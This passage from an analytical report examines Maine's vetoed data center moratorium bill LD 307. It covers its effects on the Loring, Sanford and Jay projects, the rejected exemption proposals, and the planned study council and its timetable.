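LD 307 would have allowed a data center at the former Loring Air Force Base but kept it smaller than its developer wanted. The developer of a far larger, early-stage project in Sanford could not have applied for data center permits until November 2027.

### Loring: room to open, but not to grow

LiquidCool Solutions, a Minnesota company that makes computer cooling systems, announced the Loring project in October 2025. Its local affiliate had signed a long-term lease for 115,000 square feet of warehouse space in Limestone, near the Canadian border, according to The County's *Maine’s 1st AI data center is coming to Aroostook County*. The landlord, Green 4 Maine, owns 450 acres of the former Loring base and hoped to fill several more buildings with data centers. It promoted the site's fiber-optic line and access to hydropower from New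 Brunswick.

LiquidCool planned to cool the servers by submerging them in an oil-based fluid. The company says this method needs no fans, air conditioning or water, according to Inside Climate News' *Maine’s First Major Data Center Project Touts Green Innovation*. The cooling method would not have changed the project's status under the bill. A tank of cooling fluid fits the phrase "environmental control equipment" about as well as an air conditioner does, and Committee Amendment A, the text that passed, had no exemption for facilities that save water.

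Published figures for the project's size differ. The warehouse already had 2 megawatts of power. Green 4 Maine's co-founder, Scott Hinkel, said at the announcement that the center would begin with 5 to 6 megawatts, but LiquidCool's vice chair, Herb Zien, later said it would open at 2. Versant Power had signed a will-serve agreement, a utility's commitment to supply a customer, for another 24 megawatts through an existing substation. Zien told The Daily Yonder that the center could "easily" reach the combined 26 megawatts in a couple of years. He had earlier told the Bangor Daily News that it could expand to as much as 50 megawatts, the total Hinkel said was available at the base.

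| Load | Origin of the figure | Could officials have approved it before November 2027? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 MW | Power already in the building | Yes |
| 5–6 MW | Opening size announced in October 2025 | Yes |
| 20 MW | Cap that Zien offered to accept | No, but anything slightly smaller would have been allowed |
| 26 MW | Existing power plus the Versant agreement | No |
| 50 MW | Largest expansion Zien mentioned | No |

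Officials would have enforced the limit through permits. They could have approved the center at 2 megawatts and then approved additions, as long as the total stayed below 20 megawatts. If LiquidCool had applied for an addition that brought the total to 20 megawatts or more, officials would have had to refuse the application until November 1, 2027. The Versant agreement would not have changed this, because it covered the supply of electricity, not permission to build.

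But the ban might have limited Loring less than most sites. The building and substation already existed, so LiquidCool could perhaps have added servers without applying for a new permit. Zien still treated 20 megawatts as a real limit, which was sensible for someone trying to raise money.

There was also the opposite risk, that a cautious official would count the planned growth to 26 megawatts as part of the load and refuse even the first phase. Sachs, the bill's sponsor, plainly did not intend this. On the day of the final votes, the Sun Journal again reported her saying that the moratorium was written to let Loring continue.

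Sachs's February draft would have exempted the Loring project, because it covered projects that obtained permits, licenses, lease agreements or certificates before July 2026, and LiquidCool already had its lease. Amendment A removed that exemption, so the size limit became Loring's only protection.

A few days after the committee approved the bill in March, Zien told the Bangor Daily News, "We can live with that, I think." After the final votes in April, Zien said in a statement carried by Governing that the project could go ahead under the 20-megawatt limit. The same article had listed Loring among the developments the bill would stymie, but that was true only of the larger version of the project.

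Zien said the proposed limit was already an issue in March, as the company tried to complete its financing. Lenders might reasonably have placed a lower value on a center limited to less than 20 megawatts than on one that could grow to 26 or 50, even if the restriction was due to end the following year.

LiquidCool originally expected to open around April 2026. In March, Zien hoped to finish the financing within a month and open about six months later, around October. LD 307 would have been in force by then but would not have prevented a small first phase from opening.

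The governor's veto removed the prospect of a state limit, but there appears to be no report that the center had opened by December 2026. Data Center Map's *LiquidCool Loring* lists it as planned, and Baxtel's *LiquidCool* gives 2027 as the planned year. In April, Yaout described it as a 5-megawatt facility under active construction. The continued delay suggests that the moratorium was not the main obstacle. Money is a more likely one, since Zien warned in March that nothing was certain until it was "in the bank".

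### Sanford: a project that few people knew about

The Sanford proposal became public because of the moratorium. When Sachs proposed the pause at a committee meeting on February 12, 2026, Senator Matt Harrington objected that it would harm a data center planned for his district. "You're completely blindsiding this business," Harrington said. Young (2026) credits the quotation to Maine Public in *Proposed Moratorium Puts Planned Maine Data Center at Risk*.

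According to *Sanford Data Center Plan Draws Concerns Despite Self-Generated Power Proposal* (Othot, 2026), Harrington had agreed not to disclose the project and spoke up only because of the proposed ban. That weakens the complaint, because although the developers had little warning of the moratorium, Sachs could hardly have made allowances for a project that its backers were keeping quiet. However, part of the state government did know about the project, since staff at the state energy department had met the developers.

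Many people in Sanford were surprised too. The city's planning director told the Sun Journal that he knew only what the media had reported. One councilor called for an investigation into the lack of communication. There had been similar complaints about secrecy in Wiscasset and Lewiston.

The developers appeared before the committee on February 19. Randy Gibbs, who led the project, represented the Northern New England Energy Company, a real estate holding company. He was proposing the Sanford Woods Industrial and Technical Campus, which would cover more than 1,000 acres along and near the Mousam River and include a data center, a power plant, industrial agriculture and cold storage. His family had owned the land for decades and had tried several times to develop it.

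Harrington had said the data center would use 100 to 300 megawatts and create 100 long-term jobs. Gibbs's partner, Walt Bussells, said the whole campus would start by generating 300 megawatts. The data center might therefore have used less than 300, but even 100 megawatts was five times the bill's limit.

Sanford's project would reportedly cost $300 million, a figure that The Maine Wire (2026) attributes to the Bangor Daily News. That looks too low for the entire plan, because it works out to between $1 million and $3 million per megawatt. Lewiston's failed project had the same price for only 24 megawatts, or $12.5 million per megawatt. Gibbs later wrote that the Sanford campus would add "billions of dollars" to the city's tax base, so the $300 million may have covered only a first stage.

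Sanford's city manager, Steven Buck, told legislators that the campus could increase the city's taxable property value by 80 percent and cut the tax burden on homes and businesses by 60 percent. Those figures are hard to reconcile, because if city spending stayed the same, an 80 percent larger tax base would lower the tax rate by about 44 percent. That would still be a large saving, but it depended on a data center that did not yet have an operator.

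Harrington had described the project as well along in planning. Gibbs told legislators that it was in its early stages and that signing a company to build the data center would probably take months. Harrington said that, as far as he knew, the developers had not obtained any permits.

### Whether a pause would have ended the Sanford project

Gibbs wrote in a newspaper column in early April that a blanket moratorium "will kill this opportunity for Maine". Harrington had told the committee the same thing in March.

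The bill would have kept the project from meeting Gibbs's schedule. He hoped to begin supplying power within 18 months of a data center company acquiring the property, so an acquisition in August 2026 would have set a target of February 2028. Under LD 307, the developers could not have applied for data center permits until November 2027, leaving three months for reviews and construction.

During the ban they could still have studied the land, looked for an operator, raised money and arranged a supply of natural gas. Officials might also have approved the cold storage and agricultural buildings, which were not data centers. The power plant was not a data center either, but an application that described it as serving one might have counted as "development" of a data center. Even with a permit, the plant would have lacked its main customer.

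The moratorium could plausibly have ended this version of the plan. Gibbs had no signed partner with a reason to wait, and a company that wanted computing capacity quickly could have gone to another state. It is less clear that the moratorium would have ended any chance of a data center on the site, since the family that had held the land for decades would still have had it in November 2027.

Gibbs also argued that Maine did not need a moratorium because its existing environmental permitting laws had governed major industrial projects since the 1970s. Those laws could address wetlands and land use in Sanford, but they addressed supporters' worries about electricity bills less well. On that issue, Gibbs relied mainly on the argument that the campus would be separate from the grid.

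### Would on-site power have made a difference?

Generating its own electricity would almost certainly not have exempted the Sanford data center from the bill. The text had no exception for facilities that did so, and "load" most naturally meant a facility's total electricity use. If it had meant only power taken from the grid, a fully disconnected data center would have had a load of zero at any size. Officials could then have approved a 300-megawatt facility in Sanford while refusing a 21-megawatt one connected to the grid, and the committee gave no sign of wanting that result.

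The policy argument for exempting Sanford was better than the legal one. Bussells told legislators that the campus would be "islanded" from the grid physically, operationally and financially. If so, Central Maine Power would not have needed to build new lines for it, so other customers could not have been left paying for them if the data center closed.

The plan to stay off the grid was not quite settled, however. Bussells said the developers would connect if it was beneficial, and suggested selling excess power to Central Maine Power when demand was high. By April, Gibbs was promising that the campus "will not connect to the electric grid".

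Even off the grid, the project would still have been tied to Maine's energy prices. Harrington had said that a mix of fuel cells, solar panels and batteries would supply all its power. Bussells said the fuel cells, which make electricity through a chemical reaction, would use natural gas for at least the first few years, with the aim of eventually switching to hydrogen. Representative Christopher Kessler, a Democrat on the committee, said natural gas was the main driver of Maine's electricity supply costs. A large new buyer could push up the price of gas, and households would then pay more for both gas and electricity.

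The project could have raised bills in the way Kessler described, but nobody at the meeting estimated by how much. The effect would have depended on how much gas the fuel cells used and whether the region's pipelines had spare capacity, especially in winter.

Water was a smaller problem. David Parent, superintendent of the Sanford Water District, said the district had more than twice the capacity the campus needed. Because most of the district's costs were fixed, a large new customer could lower everyone else's rates for as long as it stayed open. Gibbs later said the data center would use Maine's cold air for cooling and need only a fraction of the water that facilities elsewhere used.

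Gibbs wrote that he thought he had the outline of a compromise with committee members to let a few projects proceed if they met strict criteria. The rival Committee Amendment B, which the Legislature did not pass, included such an exemption, but it would have suited Loring better than Sanford. To qualify, a developer needed control of its site and either a binding grid connection agreement or written confirmation from the utility that enough power was available without upgrades paid for by ratepayers. LiquidCool had a lease and a commitment from Versant, so it might have won approval for the full 26 megawatts if it could show it had the money.

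Gibbs had the land but planned to run the project off the grid. Amendment B had no separate route for off-grid projects, so he might have had to obtain confirmation of grid capacity he did not intend to use. He would also have had to show that he could promptly sign a construction contract and commit the financing, which would have been difficult without an operator. The Public Utilities Commission would have had to find that the project's gas use would not materially raise other gas customers' rates or infrastructure costs.

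### Sanford after the veto

On May 19, 2026, less than three weeks after the House failed to override the veto of the state moratorium, Sanford's city council unanimously imposed an emergency pause on permits for large data centers. Budion (2026), in *Local officials look to pause data center development after state moratorium veto*, reported that the pause stalled the proposed project along the Mousam River. The pause was meant to give a task force time to review concerns about data centers, according to the Portland Press Herald.

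The city's pause was much shorter than the state's would have been. It was to last 91 days and end on August 12, according to the Portland Press Herald's *Sanford imposes emergency data center moratorium, halting Mousam River project* (2026). As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the council extended the pause or whether Gibbs has found a company to build the data center.

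## Jay: the paper mill project and the rejected exemptions

The biggest obstacle to LD 307 was a $550 million plan to put a data center in a closed paper mill in Jay, a western Maine town of fewer than 5,000 people. The developer said the moratorium would end the project. Legislators rejected proposals to let it seek an exemption, and Governor Mills gave that as her reason for vetoing the bill.

### The mill and the plan

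International Paper built the Androscoggin Mill in 1965, and it once employed more than a thousand people. Its last owner, Pixelle Specialty Solutions, stopped making paper there in March 2023. That December, Tony McDonald, a senior partner at the Maine real estate firm The Boulos Company, and New Mill Capital, which buys and resells surplus industrial equipment, formed JGT2 Redevelopment to take over the property. The property included about 1,000 acres and 1.4 million square feet of buildings, according to the Boulos article *Androscoggin Mill in Jay Maine Undergoes Transformation*. By June 2026, JGT2 had demolished roughly 425,000 square feet, the Press Herald reported.

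Sentinel Data Centers, a New York company, had agreed to occupy 1 million square feet on two floors of the mill, according to Bangor Daily News' *Proposed Maine data-center ban would kill plans for an old paper mill* (2026). JGT2 did not plan to run the data center itself. It was shipping the mill's paper machines to Pakistan and would hand over the cleared building by the end of 2026. Sentinel would then spend 2027 developing the site and open in early 2028, McDonald said in The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed after clearing legislative hurdle*.

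In her veto message, Mills cited projections of more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. A hundred jobs is perhaps a tenth of what the mill once provided, but Jay's alternative was an empty mill. The Office of the Governor noted that earlier attempts to redevelop it had failed before the town spent two years on this project.

Most local officials wanted the project. Jay's Select Board, three Franklin County commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce all wrote to Mills to support it. Selectman Gary McGrane, however, abstained when the board voted to request a veto, saying he needed more information. Shari Ouellette, who chaired the regional school board, expected the data center to bring in tax revenue for schools, but said residents should think carefully about the problems that came with it.

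Residents also had little chance to question the plan. McDonald said the developers needed nothing from the town's planning board because they were reusing a building on land already zoned for industry. They also were not asking for tax breaks, another common occasion for public debate.

### How much power it would have used

Published figures for the project's power range from 25 to 200 megawatts, largely because they measure different things.

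| Figure | What it most likely measures |
|---|---|
| 25 MW | Power from Central Maine Power, in one account that does not explain the number |
| 82 MW | The mill's existing supply agreement with Central Maine Power, and McDonald's own figure for the project |
| 150 MW | The output of a proposed solar farm next to the mill |
| 200 MW | What the grid could supply without upgrades, according to McDonald |

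The 82-megawatt figure is the most reliable. McDonald gave that figure to the Sun Journal, and *Gov. Mills vetoes landmark data center ban* (Budion, 2026) reported that the project would inherit the mill's agreement with the utility for that amount. At a steady 82 megawatts, the data center would have used about 718,000 megawatt-hours a year, or roughly 6 percent of Maine's 2024 electricity sales.

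Governing reported instead that the site would generate up to 150 megawatts from its own solar panels and draw up to 25 from Central Maine Power. But the solar farm was a separate project by Walden Renewables, a Portland developer. Walden presented it to the Select Board in February 2026 as an early plan that might take three to five years, the Sun Journal reported. Even on the shortest schedule, it would have opened about a year after the data center. The 150-megawatt figure came from the mill's old gas-fired power plant, whose connection could send about that much electricity to the regional grid. Walden had acquired rights to that connection, and the company normally sells its power to utilities and on the wholesale market.

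The 25-megawatt figure is hard to reconcile with the other details. Solar panels produce nothing at night, so an 82-megawatt data center limited to 25 megawatts from the grid would have needed very large batteries or another generator to keep running. The figure might apply only to a first phase, but neither Governing nor McDonald said so.

All of these figures are above LD 307's 20-megawatt limit, so which one is correct would not have changed whether the ban applied, but it does affect how much the project might have cost other customers. In March, McDonald said the data center would not affect the grid because the mill had long generated its own power. That argument was already weak, since Walden had told the Select Board a month earlier that the gas plant was being decommissioned. By late April, the developers were arguing instead that the grid had spare capacity. McDonald said that Central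 Maine Power estimated the grid could supply up to 200 megawatts without improvements, and that the agreement required the data center to pay for any upgrades it needed.

If McDonald was right about the capacity, the project might have lowered delivery charges by giving the utility another large customer for lines it already had. It could still have raised supply costs by adding to demand across New England.

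### Permits to start, but not to finish

McDonald told the Sun Journal that his team had every permit it needed to begin construction but would need others once the work was finished.

LD 307 also barred approvals for a data center's operation, so JGT2 could have converted the mill and then been unable to open the data center.

McDonald did not list the missing permits, but they appear to have been an air emissions license and an amended site permit. JGT2 applied to the state Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) for both in November 2026, according to Baxtel's *Sentinel*. Under LD 307, DEP could not have accepted either application until November 1, 2027.

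The ban would have ended a few months before Sentinel planned to open, so the companies could have built during the moratorium and applied for the remaining permits when it ended. The opening might then have been delayed by only months. But doing so would have meant spending most of $550 million on the building without knowing whether DEP would license it, or whether legislators would extend the ban or pass stricter rules in 2027. McDonald's statement to the Select Board that "the moratorium would kill this project" was therefore plausible, though its truth depended on how much risk Sentinel and its lenders would accept.

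### The exemption in Committee Amendment B

Committee Amendment B, the energy committee's rival text, set out a procedure for exempting developers from the moratorium.

A developer or operator would first petition the Public Utilities Commission (PUC), which would then hold an adjudicatory proceeding, a formal hearing in which it decides a case on evidence. To qualify for an exemption, a project would have to meet nine criteria, five about the developer and four about the data center. The PUC could still refuse a project that met all nine, because the amendment left the decision to its discretion.

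The PUC could consult environmental and energy officials and local water authorities, and it could attach conditions to its order. The order would lift the moratorium for that project, but the developer would still have to take the order to the town or state agency and apply for the usual permits.

Jay would have met some of the criteria easily, and others only with a committed operator.

| What the PUC had to find | How Jay compares |
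|---|---|
| The developer controlled the site before the law took effect | Met. JGT2 bought the mill in December 2023. |
| Before the same date, it had a binding grid connection agreement, or the utility's written confirmation of capacity that needed no upgrades funded through rates | Probably met. The mill had an 82 MW agreement, but JGT2 would have needed to show that it had taken it over or get written confirmation. |
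| It could promptly sign a binding construction or redevelopment contract | Likely while Sentinel was involved, doubtful afterward. |
| It could promptly make a substantial financial commitment | Unclear. The developers published no details of their financing. |
| It had arranged with the utility to pay the full cost of any upgrades | Probably met, if the agreement was as McDonald described it. |
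| The project would not materially raise transmission and distribution costs for ratepayers | Plausible, because the mill already had heavy electrical connections, but the PUC would have had to check. |
| Its demand would not exceed the level in the agreement or confirmation | Met at 82 MW. |
| Its water use and discharge would not materially harm local water resources or systems | Probably met. The developers expected to use far less water than the paper mill had. |
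| Its gas use would not materially raise other gas customers' rates or infrastructure needs | Probably met, since the developers planned to demolish the gas-fired plant. |

The Jay project fit these tests much better than the Sanford project, which had no operator and no plans to use the grid. Its main weakness was timing, because JGT2 could not have petitioned for an exemption until the law took effect in late July, and Sentinel withdrew in June. Sentinel might have stayed if an exemption had been attainable, but a developer without an operator would have struggled to prove that it could finance a $550 million project.

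The amendment also set no deadline for the PUC's decision. The ban would have lasted only 15 months, so a slow hearing could have used up much of the time an exemption was meant to save.

The cost test had a significant gap because it covered the cost of delivering electricity, through transmission and distribution, but not the price of the electricity itself. The PUC could have exempted a project that used existing lines efficiently but added 82 megawatts to the region's demand, although it might have been able to address some of the effects by attaching conditions.

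Under Amendment B, if an exempted data center reduced delivery rates by sharing the grid's fixed costs, the PUC had to pass the savings on to ratepayers by the utility's next general rate case or stranded cost proceeding. Until November 2027, an exempted project could increase its demand only if the PUC approved after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and only to a maximum of 100 megawatts delivered through the utility's lines. Jay might have gone from 82 to 100 megawatts, but it could not have used the 200 that McDonald said were available.

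A separate clause prohibited state financial incentives for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until the same date. It covered grants, loans, refundable or transferable tax credits and other discretionary benefits, except those already final and legally binding. The clause made no exception for projects that the PUC exempted from the moratorium, so a developer could have had permission to build but no state money. It applied only to state bodies, so a town could still have offered its own tax break. Since JGT2 had not asked for public funding, the prohibition would probably have cost it little.

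The fiscal note for Amendment B allocated $201,608 for consultants to help the PUC with exemption reviews. The PUC gets its budget by charging the utilities it regulates, so electricity customers might ultimately have paid for reviews of private developers' projects.

### House Amendment A and the 29–115 vote

Supporters of an exemption tried again on the House floor on April 6 with House Amendment A (H-969). The amendment would have added an exemption process to Committee Amendment A, the text that eventually passed.

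An April 1 fiscal note from the Maine Legislature almost certainly describes this proposal. It covers a Sachs amendment that required the PUC to apply "additional review criteria" to projects seeking exemptions. The PUC could charge filing fees to recover its costs, so developers would have paid for at least part of the review.

The criteria appear to have been simpler than those in Committee Amendment B. Citizen Portal's *House narrows data-center moratorium, rejects narrow carve-out for Jay project* (2026), an AI-written summary of the debate, describes a test of whether a project was viable and would have minimal impact on the grid. The headline calls the amendment a carve-out for Jay, but the fiscal note refers to projects in general, and Budion reported that legislators had both Jay and Sanford in mind. The Sanford project might have passed a grid test because it planned to stay off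 the grid, but without an operator it would have had trouble proving it was viable.

The House rejected the amendment 115 to 29, with six members not voting, according to the Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 735* (2026). The votes in favor came from the Speaker and Representatives Archer, Bridgeo, Bunker, Dill, Farrin, Friedmann, Gere, Hall, Hasenfus, Henderson, Jackson, Julia, Lajoie, Lee, Lyman, Mason, Mastraccio, Morris, Poirier, Quint, Roberts, Rollins, Sargent, Schmersal-Burgess, Strout, Tuell, S.J. Wood and Woodsome.

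Sachs voted against the amendment, even though PolicyRisk's *Maine LD 307*, a history of the bill, lists it under her motion. Neither record gives her reason. She told Bloomberg Government that she had worked with the Mills administration on the bill, and Mills wanted an exemption, so Sachs may have proposed it to let the House decide without supporting it herself. That is a guess, but the fiscal note shows that her amendment was being prepared several days before the vote.

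Many opponents of the moratorium also did not support the exemption. Steven Foster, a Republican from Dexter who later spoke against the bill because of its effect on jobs, voted no along with Sachs. On the same day, 62 members voted against Committee Amendment A itself. Even if all 29 votes for the exemption came from that group, at least 33 of the moratorium's opponents did not support it.

One explanation is that some of them objected to rescuing a single project. According to Citizen Portal's summary, a Representative Boyer argued that the measure should be "all or nothing" and refused to support a carve-out for one town. Two members named Boyer served in the House, and both voted no. Some opponents may also have calculated that a bill without an exemption would be easier to defeat or more likely to draw a veto, but nothing in the record shows this.

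The Senate also rejected exemption proposals that week. On April 10, with the bill still awaiting final passage, Mills repeated that "there needs to be a carveout for Jay," according to the Bangor Daily News.

### Whether Jay deserved an exemption

Supporters of the Jay project argued that it would avoid much of the harm that had led legislators to propose the moratorium, because it would reuse industrial buildings, water systems and power connections instead of clearing undeveloped land and building new lines. McDonald told the Select Board that his company was "not the bogeyman" the bill's drafters feared. He also stressed that not every data center hosts artificial intelligence, but that distinction had little to do with LD 307, since an 82-megawatt data center puts the same demand on the grid whatever its computers are doing.

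The economic case was stronger. Jay had lost its main employer and much of its tax revenue, and it had a buyer for a building that few other businesses could use. Waiting was a clear risk for the town, because if Sentinel left, nobody could promise that another company would take its place in November 2027. Patrick Woodcock, the head of the Maine State Chamber of Commerce, warned in his letter to Mills that a ban without exceptions would also make Maine less competitive for later investment.

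There was also a fairness argument, because JGT2 had bought the mill, obtained construction permits and signed up an operator under rules that the bill would have changed partway through the project. Sachs's February draft exempted projects that already held permits or leases, which would probably have covered Jay, but Committee Amendment A dropped that exemption.

However, JGT2 had not made it easy for legislators to consider its plans. The committee voted for the moratorium on March 5, eight days before the Bangor Daily News first reported on the data center. McDonald said the company had not been trying to keep the project secret, but Sachs complained to Bloomberg Government that several projects had surfaced only after she proposed the bill.

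The complaint about special treatment was stronger against an exemption written for Jay than against one open to any project, because other struggling towns could reasonably ask why their mills shouldn't get one too. A PUC process with published criteria would have removed much of that objection, even though Jay was the project most likely to qualify. An exemption for Jay would have left the ban in place everywhere else, though some rural legislators also worried about leaving other towns without protection, according to Citizen Portal.

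Sachs's main objection, which she made to WBUR, was that the tradeoffs had not been shown to benefit ratepayers, water use or local economies. She also told Bloomberg Government that such projects had regional and statewide effects. Most of the reassuring claims about the Jay project came from its developers. McDonald supplied the utility's estimate of spare capacity, and no public, independent study had examined the project's effect on electricity prices.

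An exemption hearing could have tested those claims before officials issued any more permits. Committee Amendment B was therefore a better answer to Sachs's concern than a simple carve-out, which would have let the project proceed without added review. But neither the hearing's delivery-cost test nor a promise to pay for upgrades would have settled the effect on supply prices, one of the issues the bill's study council was supposed to examine.

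### The operator leaves and the plan returns

The veto kept the moratorium from blocking the project, but Sentinel pulled out less than two months later. In June, Jay's town manager, Shiloh LaFreniere, announced that the company did not intend to move forward "at this point" and that the data center was on hold, New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported. JGT2 was talking to other interested parties. The developers had tentatively planned to break ground in July.

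Sachs said she had never seen evidence for the promised jobs and other benefits, which seemed "overstated at best," according to Maine Morning Star's *Jay data center on hold indefinitely as company backs out* (2026). Sentinel's departure shows that the project was less secure than the veto message implied by describing it as under contract. The moratorium could still have done harm, since Sentinel gave no public reason for leaving and months of uncertainty over the bill may have contributed.

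Valigra (2026) reported in *Developer revives data center plan for old Maine paper mill* that JGT2 revived the plan in November. It is unclear who would operate the data center. According to a headline on Baxtel's page, the revived project is "with Sentinel", but the same page still lists Sentinel's project as withdrawn.

A day after JGT2 filed the new applications with the state, Governor-elect Hannah Pingree responded that Jay should not be a "testing ground" for data centers, according to Valigra (2026), in *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn’t be data center ‘testing ground’*. JGT2 has scheduled an open house for December 10 to answer questions about the proposal, according to The Maine Monitor's *Jay Select Board updated on plans for three large-scale projects*.

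## The study council and the timetable for new rules

Section 2 of Committee Amendment A would have created the Maine Data Center Coordination Council to advise the state on rules for data centers. The Department of Energy Resources, the state's energy planning agency, would have convened it. The council could have recommended laws and policies but not adopted them.

Sachs first proposed the council without a moratorium. When she introduced it in February 2026, she told the energy committee that it was "not about accelerating or discouraging development". She wanted the state to evaluate data centers before anyone made commitments that were hard to undo. At the same hearing, Shapiro (2026), testifying for the Natural Resources Council of Maine, an environmental group, suggested that legislators consider a moratorium on projects above a certain size until protections were ready. Sachs proposed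 a moratorium a week later.

### Four goals and eight tasks

The council's goals were to protect ratepayers, keep the electric grid reliable, minimize environmental harm and enable responsible economic development in appropriate places. It also had to consider the state's existing policies on renewable energy, greenhouse gases, broadband, natural resources and economic development. The amendment did not rank the goals, although they can conflict. For example, a data center with its own gas plant might put less strain on the grid but add to emissions.

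The Maine Legislature's text listed eight tasks:

1. Review data center laws that other states had considered or adopted.
2. Evaluate forecasts of electricity demand in Maine and New England, and whether the grid and power supply could keep up.
3. Find ways to keep data centers from raising other customers' bills.
4. Review how existing state programs and financial tools apply to data centers.
5. Assess effects on water, emissions, land and host communities, and find ways to reduce them.
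6. Consider what information developers should have to share, and the use of nondisclosure agreements.
7. Offer guidance to help towns judge a project's effects and benefits.
8. Recommend which public bodies should do what, and how quickly, when a developer approaches the state or a town.

The council would have looked at cost allocation, or who pays for what on the grid, to protect other customers' bills. Suppose a data center needs a $30 million substation. If the utility spread that cost across 600,000 customers, each would pay an average of $50, before financing costs. The state could instead require the data center to pay all of it, as Committee Amendment B would have done for projects that won an exemption. Allocation would be harder if the substation also allowed a nearby town to grow, because regulators would have to decide how much of the $30 million was for the data center.

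Other states offered models. Shapiro pointed to a Minnesota law that directs utility regulators to create a "very large customer class", so that the cost of serving data centers doesn't fall on everyone else. Colan told the committee that states with many data centers were also starting to require large customers to secure their own power supply. That requirement would address data centers' effect on supply prices, which charging them for substations does not.

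The council was also supposed to consider demand response, in which a customer uses less power when the grid is under strain, usually in return for a payment or a lower rate. On a very cold evening, for instance, a 60-megawatt data center might drop to 45 megawatts for four hours by postponing computing jobs that could wait. That 15-megawatt reduction would equal the average use of about 20,000 Maine homes. A facility training an AI model could do this more easily than one running a hospital's records system. If the operator switched to diesel generators instead of doing less computing, the grid would still benefit, but the exhaust would affect people living nearby.

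The council's work on nondisclosure agreements would have addressed one of the complaints from Wiscasset. It might have recommended letting towns keep a developer's name private during land negotiations, but not the project's size. Shapiro wanted projects to operate without such agreements at all, but the amendment didn't go that far. It directed the council to identify the information that grid operators, utilities, state agencies and policy makers needed, but did not mention residents. The council could have recommended better disclosure to officials while leaving the public as poorly informed as before.

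A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer promises benefits to the community that hosts its project. A data center owner might agree to pay a town $500,000 a year for schools and firefighting, test its generators only on weekday afternoons, and hire some local workers. These promises can cover subjects that a building permit does not. But a small town negotiating alone with a large company may not know what to ask for or how to write a promise it can enforce.

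Sachs argued that local officials are often the first to hear from developers but may lack the technical help to assess a large project. The Maine Monitor reported that Wiscasset's selectboard was already trying to write its own process for handling proposals, with no set date for finishing. Guidance from the council could have spared other towns some of that work.

The review of state programs would have overlapped with LD 713, a bill that legislators sent to the governor on the same day as LD 307. LD 713 barred data centers that start operating after July from two business tax programs and required a study of other incentives by November 4, according to the Sun Journal.

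### Who would have sat on the council

The council would have had 14 members, including a chair. Officials and the heads of organizations named in the bill could have sent someone in their place.

| Member | Seats |
|---|---|
| Commissioner of Energy Resources, as chair | 1 |
| Heads of the state's community affairs office, economic development department and environmental protection department | 3 |
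| The public advocate and the chair of the Public Utilities Commission (PUC) | 2 |
| President of the Maine Connectivity Authority, which works to expand broadband | 1 |
| Representatives of Central Maine Power, Versant Power and the state's cooperative and municipally owned utilities | 3 |
| Representative of the Maine Municipal Association, which speaks for towns and cities | 1 |
| Executive director of the Wabanaki Alliance, a coalition of tribes in Maine | 1 |
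| Representative of an environmental group | 1 |
| Representative of a labor organization | 1 |

The council would have had 14 members, as Bloomberg Government reported. The governor's veto message and the Sun Journal put the number at 13, probably because they left out the chair.

State officials and utilities would have held nine of the seats. The energy commissioner would have chaired the council and appointed several members, including those for environmental groups, labor and towns. This arrangement would have given the governor's administration a lot of influence over the recommendations, but it would also have included people who could carry some of them out.

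The bill reserved no council seat for the data center industry or any other business group. The Sun Journal listed business advocates among the members, but the closest match in the bill was the economic development commissioner. The bill also reserved no seat for legislators, water districts or ISO-NE, the regional grid operator. The public advocate would have represented households as electricity customers, but residents of places where developers wanted to build had no seat of their own.

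Committee Amendment B added a 14th seat, in addition to the chair's, for someone with "technical expertise in data center design and operation". This member could have been a developer's employee or an independent engineer, and could have told the council, for example, how much a data center can realistically cut its power use on a cold evening.

The case for leaving developers off the council was that they would profit from weak rules. But the utilities, which had three seats, also had an interest in the outcome, since data centers could bring them new sales and construction. Bowman had supported the council on behalf of Central Maine Power. Amendment A let the energy commissioner invite outside experts and interested groups to comment or assist, so the industry could have taken part without a seat.

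### Six months and $95,000

The council would have had to hold at least five meetings and let the public comment on its draft findings. Its final report, with any proposed legislation, would have been due to the governor and the Legislature's energy committee by February 1, 2027.

When Sachs proposed the moratorium, she said the council would spend the next year studying the issues (Bangor Daily News, 2026). The final bill would have left it about half that time, because LD 307 would have taken effect on July 29, 2026, 187 days before the report was due. The energy department could have prepared earlier, but the council would still have needed a draft by about December to leave time for comments. The Advisory Council that Mills created after her veto started about three months sooner than LD 307's council would have, and its draft was out for comment in early December (Budion, 2026, *In draft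 report, advisory council says Maine needs thorough protections*).

The bill provided a one-time $95,000 for technical consultants and people to run the meetings. Legislators later moved this cost from the state's General Fund to the PUC. At $200 an hour, the money would have paid for 475 hours of work, or about 12 weeks from one full-time consultant. The $95,000 was less than half of what Amendment B set aside for exemption reviews. State agency staff would have had to do the rest of the work within their existing budgets.

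That could have paid for a decent review of other states' laws and a set of guidelines for towns, but probably not for detailed new modeling of the New England grid as well, so the council would have had to rely on forecasts from ISO-NE and the utilities.

### Why the moratorium would have ended in November 2027

The November date gave the Legislature one full session to act on the council's report, with enough time afterward for ordinary laws to take effect before officials could accept applications again. The Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 3, Chapter 1. Organization of the Legislature* requires that session, the first regular session, to adjourn by the third Wednesday in June.

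| Date | What would have happened |
|---|---|
| July 29, 2026 | The moratorium begins, and the energy department can convene the council |
| February 1, 2027 | The council's report is due |
| June 16, 2027 | Deadline for the Legislature to adjourn |
| September 15, 2027 | Ordinary laws take effect, if the Legislature adjourns on its deadline |
| November 1, 2027 | The moratorium ends |

Legislators would have had four and a half months to turn the report into law, followed by the usual 90-day wait before it took effect. That schedule left about six weeks to spare, because the Legislature could have adjourned as late as August 2 and still had ordinary laws in force on November 1.

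Some slack in the timetable was sensible because legislators can extend a session. In 2026 their deadline was April 15, but they returned to deal with vetoes and adjourned on April 29, according to Preti Flaherty's *Legislature Finally Adjourns Sine Die* (2026).

The end date was at first explicitly tied to the legislative calendar. When the energy committee voted on March 5, the pause was to last until 90 days after the first session of the next Legislature adjourned, which Sachs expected to be around October 2027, the Sun Journal reported. The amendment filed later that month replaced this formula with November 1.

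The amendment's summary gives no reason for the change, but with a fixed date, developers and town officials would know when the ban ended without following the Legislature's calendar. The formula could also have ended the ban too soon if legislators had closed the regular session early and finished in a special session, as they did in 2023 and 2025. If the regular session had ended in March 2027, the ban might have ended in June, before any new data center law took effect.

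Sachs's first proposal would have kept the moratorium in place until July 1, 2028, long enough for the Legislature to try again to pass new rules in its 2028 session. The committee chose November 2027 instead, which shortened the wait for developers but gave legislators only one chance to pass rules before the moratorium ended.

### If no new law had passed in time

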